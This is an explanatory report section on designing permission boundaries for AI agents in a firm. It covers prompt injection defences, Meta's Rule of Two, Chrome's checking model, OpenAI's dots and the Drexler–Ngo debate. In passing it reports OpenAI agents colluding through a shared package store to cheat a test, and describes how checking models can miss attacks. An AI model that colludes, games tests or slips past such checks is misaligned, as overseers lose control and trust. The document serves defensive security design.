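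Permissions can fail too, because the code enforcing them may contain mistakes. The OpenAI agents that left each other messages in a shared package store had found such a mistake, and stronger models will be better at finding them. But the firm can fix a mistake once someone discovers it, whereas it can't stop a model from doing arithmetic on the emails it needs to read.

Twin Agent withholds permissions from the reading agent, which limits what that agent can do even when an attacker controls it completely. It protects the acting agent by keeping the attacker's text from it, but only partly, since a hint can carry some of that text.

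Hu and colleagues argue that a good limit on hints exists because useful information is short and successful attacks are long. Suppose the acting agent needs at least *u* characters to do its job and an attacker needs at least *v* characters to mislead it. Any limit *b* with

*u* ≤ *b* < *v*

keeps the agent both useful and safe. A more capable acting agent should need less help, which lowers *u*. If it also resists attacks better, *v* rises and the gap widens from both ends. In reality there is no sharp threshold, because the chance of a successful attack rises gradually with length.

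The design depends on *v* being large, and the competition results are no guarantee that a more capable model will make it large. Better attackers will also look for shorter attacks, such as a false statement about a supplier's bank account. A more capable agent may be better at checking that statement against other evidence, but only if it has some. If the firm's approved supplier list is in code that the acting agent can't change, the attack fails even if the agent believes the statement.

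In Hu and colleagues' bug-fixing tests, Twin Agent with hints of 50 or 100 characters cost about twice as much to run as a single agent. A capable model makes this kind of split more useful, but the split still adds to the running cost.

### Many services or one general agent

Researchers debated the long-run version of this question before today's agents existed. Many expected AI development to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the form of one agent that could do almost anything and improve itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a collection of bounded services could do the same work, even at a level far beyond human ability.

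Drexler's argument starts from the services people want from AI, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every ability. When people want a new service, other AI services can help develop it, and another can coordinate the results. Together, the services are as general as a single agent, so Drexler saw no compelling practical reason to build one.

Drexler thought the services would also be easier to control. Developers can test each component separately, decide what information it receives and keeps, and have independently built systems look for faults in each other's work. One control he lists, "knowledge metering", relies on ignorance by limiting the information a component gets. But he did not think safety required ignorant systems. A translation service can use broad knowledge of the world to improve its translations and still do nothing except translate.

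In a later argument for what he calls open agencies, Drexler writes that separating roles can make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic. That means a lower *L₂* in the formula at the start of this section. The 2019 report makes the bolder claim that the services model sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality, so *C* would stay small however capable the systems become.

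Richard Ngo disputed this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo agreed that services might replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman agent, but expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually, because many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. Writing the post, for example, required Ngo to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it continually, and Ngo could not see how separate services would share that work.

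Ngo also argued that people aren't good at designing the divisions. Systems that learned a task end to end were already beating systems whose parts people had specified. And if many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build them once, in one system. Drexler's supporters then face a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete.

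Ngo has so far been closer to right about how developers build models. One large model now writes code, reads invoices, translates and answers questions about science, because most of what it learns for one job helps with the others. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that Drexler says little about the trend towards very big models, or about when people would want agents even if they had other kinds of powerful systems.

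Drexler's forecast was more accurate about how people use the models. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent essay, he says systems with several components have become dominant and orchestrating them has become central. He is judging his own forecast, and he overstates its success. Anthropic tells developers to start with a single agent, and Cognition's current design lets only one agent write. But even a single agent usually works inside a program that limits its tools and checks its calls, which is closer to Drexler's bounded service than to an unrestricted agent.

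The limits on an agent now come from its surroundings rather than from the model itself. The firm's staff agent and payment agent can run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions, data and permissions. Drexler's argument for limiting what each part can do still holds up well, because a login restricts a general model's access as firmly as a narrow one's.

The argument for independent checks holds up less well as models become more capable. Drexler wrote that such checks need diversity among AI systems, and reported the argument that general agents with the same knowledge and objectives would in effect be one agent. Copies of one model come close to meeting that description. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that even models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Drexler also wrote that designers can readily avoid collusion, but his remedy depends on differences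 between systems, and the OpenAI agents that worked together to cheat their test nearly all ran on the same model.

It is still unclear whether unified agents will outperform split ones, and results so far vary with the task. In tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, splitting greatly improved performance on financial analysis but seriously harmed it on step-by-step planning. Ngo's example of writing an essay resembles the planning task, since each sentence depends on the whole.

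Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind make an economic case for many agents. They argue that the best model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialised agents. They expect this to hold even if the best models become much cheaper, because a specialist may still be slightly cheaper. This gives a firm a reason to use several models, but not to give them different permissions.

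They also warn that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. Drexler's approach doesn't remove this risk. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly suggests that groups of coordinated agents could become superintelligent, either by deliberate design or through a market in AI services. Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that services might combine into something that behaves like an agent, and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

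Tests of individual agents could miss this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. For the firm, that would mean testing the staff, mail and payment agents together, since agents that each pass their own tests may still together be able to find a salary, write to a supplier and send money.

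## Where should the boundaries go in a working deployment?

Government agencies, security groups and AI developers have published advice on protecting agents like the firm's. Most of it assumes that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and focuses on what the model can then reach.

### What the guidance agrees on

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests judging each tool by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to it. So the firm should ask what a thief could do with its payment tool, even if its model has never paid a false invoice in testing. David C prefers safeguards that limit the system's actions and don't depend on a language model. He distrusts filters that block known phrases, because attackers can endlessly reword an instruction. If a deployer can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

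*Design principles*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, states the same view: "The agent itself is not a trust boundary." AWS recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the privileges it needs, keeping separate memory for each user and agent, and having a person approve critical actions.

In December 2025, OWASP, a community that publishes software security guidance, announced a list of risks specific to agents (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). The list introduced a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege. The firm's mail agent might need permission to write to suppliers, but it doesn't need the freedom to decide on its own to chase one for a refund. Microsoft's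 *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the danger as an agent that works as designed and still takes steps a person would be unlikely to approve. To counter tool misuse, OWASP recommends approval of individual actions, sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic, according to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) revised its broader list, which covers all language model applications. For the first time, it compared the experts' ranking with a large collection of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. The project also took on the Agent Control Standard, which extends its advice to enforcing limits while an agent runs.

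This guidance still leaves the model a good deal to decide. The rule of thumb from Willison and Bista's exchange, which David C repeats, would limit the mail agent to what a supplier may do while the agent reads that supplier's email, but the model would still have to choose among the permitted replies. The guidance is also more useful for keeping strangers out than for deciding what colleagues may know. Separate memories would stop Dana's salary from appearing in someone else's conversation, but the firm still has to decide whether her manager may see it and for what purpose.

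### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the most specific rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session, meaning the life of one context window: reading untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

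Meta's main example is an assistant that manages someone's email. A spam message contains instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and send them to the attacker. The designer can stop this in any of three ways.

| What the designer removes | What the assistant can still do |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Read mail from trusted senders, search the inbox and send replies |
| Private data | Read and send anything, but only in a test environment with no real data |
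| Free communication | Read everything, but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft |

Meta's Rule of Two resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, which Meta credits, but it also covers actions that change something, such as making payments. An agent that reads strangers' email and can pay from the firm's account breaks the rule even if it can't send data out.

Someone still has to decide what counts as sensitive. The agent running OpenAI's vending machine took requests from customers and could change prices. If its pricing system was sensitive, the agent had all three properties and needed supervision. If not, it had only two, and the rule would have allowed it to sell a $100 item for 50 cents without supervision.

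The rule also does little to prevent disclosure between colleagues. An internal assistant with access to payroll and a way to send messages can satisfy it by reading only text from trusted staff, and still tell an engineer what a colleague earns. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and cautions that a compliant design can fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

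Meta expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background work where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive. It is researching whether oversight agents could give the approval instead. A model would then be making the decision again, so the approval would be only as safe as that model's judgment and the evidence it receives.

### Google's checking model in Chrome

Chrome's agent has to read untrusted web pages and act on them, often on sites where the user has logged in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits the agent. One model, the planner, reads the pages and proposes each action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects it. The critic receives the user's goal and a description of the action, but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects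 an action, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user.

Both models are versions of Gemini, so they may make some of the same mistakes. But the critic works from different evidence, which should help more than adding another model that has read the same hostile page. It should be good at catching an action unrelated to the request, such as opening a payroll site when the user asked for printer paper. It is probably weaker when the attacker alters an action the user did request. If the critic is told only that the agent is about to submit a payment on the right site, it can't detect a wrong amount.

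Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. The design has one set of sites that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. A gating function, likewise shielded from web content, decides which sites are relevant. When the planner wants to open a new site, the gating function is a variant of the critic, so a model draws the boundary and the browser enforces it. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before adding more.

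Some of Chrome's protections involve no model judgment. Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent visits one. It stops the agent from opening web addresses that the model has made up, since these could leak private data. The agent also needs the user's permission to sign in with a saved password, which the model can't access directly.

The boundary is less clear for purchases and messages. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before them, using both fixed and model-based checks. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the business version more confidently, saying that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. But a model may still have to recognise that a button labelled "Continue" completes a purchase. Neither post gives an attack success rate for the whole system.

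In the business version, an agent also can't open data that the employee using it isn't allowed to open. That is a sensible upper limit, but it can allow far more access than a task needs. For example, a finance director's agent would have access to payroll even when its task was to book a train.

### Personal agents with the user's own accounts

OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are closer to the single-agent design. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Users can choose from more than 4,000 apps (Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026). A dot also looks for useful work without being asked. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's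 price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

The limits on a ChatGPT dot depend on what it is doing. While it looks for ways to help in the background, it uses read-only tools. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that when the dot signs in through the password manager 1Password, the user approves the login and the model never sees the password. But the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so if the user approves a login on Monday, the dot might still use it on Tuesday after reading a hostile email.

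OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password. For payments and bookings, the dot is only "designed to ask" first. Users can also set their own rules, and OpenAI runs a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences reduce but don't eliminate the risk from injected instructions. The dot has to judge almost everything else, including what would be helpful, which connected apps to consult and what to tell the people it writes to.

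OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, which covers an earlier product, is more cautious and tells users to enable only the apps needed for the current task and to avoid open-ended requests such as checking their email and handling everything. A dot is useful largely because it takes on that kind of continuing responsibility, so a careful user has to give up some of what the product offers. For persistent agents it runs itself, OpenAI combines sandboxes, automatic review, monitoring and a separate identity for each agent.

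In a business, each member gets a personal dot, which divides access by person. A salesperson's dot has no payroll access if the salesperson has none. But if the finance director connects payroll, email and the accounts software, that dot can access nearly everything the firm wanted to keep separate. The firm's boundaries don't apply to that dot, so the firm also needs a rule about which accounts staff may connect. In Enterprise workspaces, dots are on unless an administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

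### Working through the firm's design

The firm can begin by listing its audiences, data and tools. Its audiences are staff, customers and suppliers, but "suppliers" has to include anyone who can send the firm an email, even a thief using a supplier's account. The data includes payroll, customer records and the inbox and, less obviously, purchase orders, logs and the list of suppliers' bank accounts. The tools look up records, read and send email, and make payments.

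Next, the firm marks the actions it can't undo and the secrets no outsider may learn. It can't reliably recover a payment to a stranger or recall an email. Changing a bank account in its supplier list also belongs with the irreversible actions, because the firm could correct the change only if someone noticed before the next payment went out. The secrets include salaries, passwords, the most the firm would pay for its supplies, and one customer's details when another customer is asking.

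Then the firm removes access that no task needs. No agent has to delete email or edit the supplier list. The customer agent can explain Mr Reyes's refund without seeing the note about his back operation. The pension provider's emails reveal salaries, so they should go to a mailbox that no agent reads. The agents that answer staff and customers' questions about refunds don't have to query other agents. A short program can take an order number and return a status and a date. If a customer is asking, the program first checks that they placed the order.

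To separate reading untrusted text from making payments, the firm keeps its payment form and adds the missing currency field and a yes-or-no field for changed bank details. It can also replace the payment agent with an ordinary program, because matching an invoice to a purchase order requires only a comparison, and a program can't be persuaded by a false story. The program pays only accounts on the supplier list, pays each order once, and sends anything over £1,000 or without a matching order to the finance director. If the form shows changed bank details, someone phones the supplier on a number the firm already has.

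The mail agent should also see only one supplier's emails at a time. If it reads every supplier's email in one context window, a message from Harlow Paper could make it put another supplier's prices in a reply. The firm can prevent this by starting a new session for each supplier and having code load only that supplier's emails and payment dates, so it doesn't need a separate agent for each one. Code also sets the supplier number on the form and the address for replies, and the agent can't change them.

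| Part | Can read | Can do without a person | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff agent | The logged-in employee's payroll record; refund status | Answer that employee | How to explain a payslip; when to pass a question to a person |
| Customer agent | The logged-in customer's orders and refund status | Answer that customer | What the customer is asking; how to reply to a complaint |
| Mail agent | One supplier's emails and payment dates | Fill in a payment form; send a fixed notice of the payment date | Which emails are invoices; what to put in other replies, which a person sends |
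| Payment program | Payment forms, purchase orders and the supplier list | Pay matching invoices up to £1,000 | Nothing |

Suppose the Harlow email takes over the mail agent completely, with hidden demands to reveal everyone's salary and pay £4,800 to a new account. The agent has no way to reach payroll. It enters £4,800 on the form, but the program finds an order for £480 and holds the payment for the finance director. The form has no field for the new account number. The agent can still draft a misleading reply, which is one reason a person sends the replies.

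Under the Rule of Two, the agent could arguably send its own replies too, because the session contains nothing that must be kept from Harlow. The firm has a different reason to keep a person involved, because a reply could agree to a price rise. Sending the payment dates automatically leaves that person fewer drafts to approve, so they are more likely to read them properly.

This layout will block some legitimate requests. The payroll manager has to use the payroll software directly, and a colleague who needs Dana's emergency contact has to ask a manager. The agents should name someone who can help instead of just refusing.

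### Testing the boundaries

The layout has 11 routes, the eight from the earlier version with fixed routes and three new ones for looking up refunds and payment dates. At two tests per route, the firm needs at least 22 tests.

The firm can test the routes without trying to fool a model. As in Jing's experiment, the tester can assume that an attacker already controls the agent, then act in the agent's place and send the payment program wrong amounts, repeated invoices and another supplier's number. Ordinary code should respond the same way each time, so these tests don't have to run hundreds of times. The firm can reuse them whenever it changes the model, and must rerun them whenever it changes the code or the permissions. It still needs test conversations to check what it leaves to the models' judgment, such as whether the customer agent promises discounts that don't exist.

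David C also advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, including failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. Splitting capabilities makes this activity easier to recognize. A single agent may have good reason to open payroll, but the mail agent never does, so even one attempt is worth investigating.

### A split that isn't worth its cost

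Although the mail agent handles the most dangerous text, it can no longer do much damage if hijacked, so the firm has little to gain from dividing it again into one agent that reads each email and another that writes the reply and fills in the form. Suppose the worst realistic result is that the firm pays £1,000 for a genuine order before the goods arrive and never gets the money back. If the chance of that is 5% a year, the expected loss is £50 a year.

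A second agent could therefore save at most £50 a year, and it would save less in practice because the reading agent could still pass on a false amount. Maintaining another prompt and message format would probably cost more than £50 a year in staff time. Replies would also get worse if the agent writing them couldn't see the supplier's question. If the firm let the program pay up to £100,000 without approval, the same 5% chance would mean an expected loss of £5,000, and another check might be worthwhile, though lowering the limit would be cheaper.

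### When the answer changes

An agent that serves one user and works with public data may not need to be split. Meta's example is a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms, using a sandboxed browser with no saved logins. An attacker could still mislead the assistant or make it do useless work, but could steal little beyond what the user typed into the request. A single agent is the better choice here, as long as nobody later connects it to the user's email.

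In a regulated records system, such as a hospital's, code should control who can open each record, even though this will produce more wrongful refusals. GPT-5.4 broke the access rules in GateMem's hospital tests far too often for real medical records, even with the full history. But a refusal can endanger a patient, so clinicians need an emergency override, with a log that someone reviews afterwards. A developer may set separate conditions for using its general product in this work, as OpenAI does for healthcare customers.

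The firm also has less control once its suppliers use agents of their own. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. The firm can set permissions for its own mail agent but not for Harlow's. The firm should treat a message from Harlow's agent like any other outside email unless the two companies have agreed on rules and a way to verify each other's agents.

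Some tasks can't be planned before reading untrusted material. If Harlow writes that the usual paper is out of stock, the firm may want an agent to search the web for alternatives and compare them with what it has paid before. Meta's rule allows for this with a one-way switch. The agent first searches the web with no access to the firm's data. Code then turns off the agent's web and email access before letting it open the price history. By then the agent may have read a hostile page, but it can't send the prices out or place an order. It can recommend a supplier to an employee, who should check the recommendation before buying because a hostile page may have influenced it.
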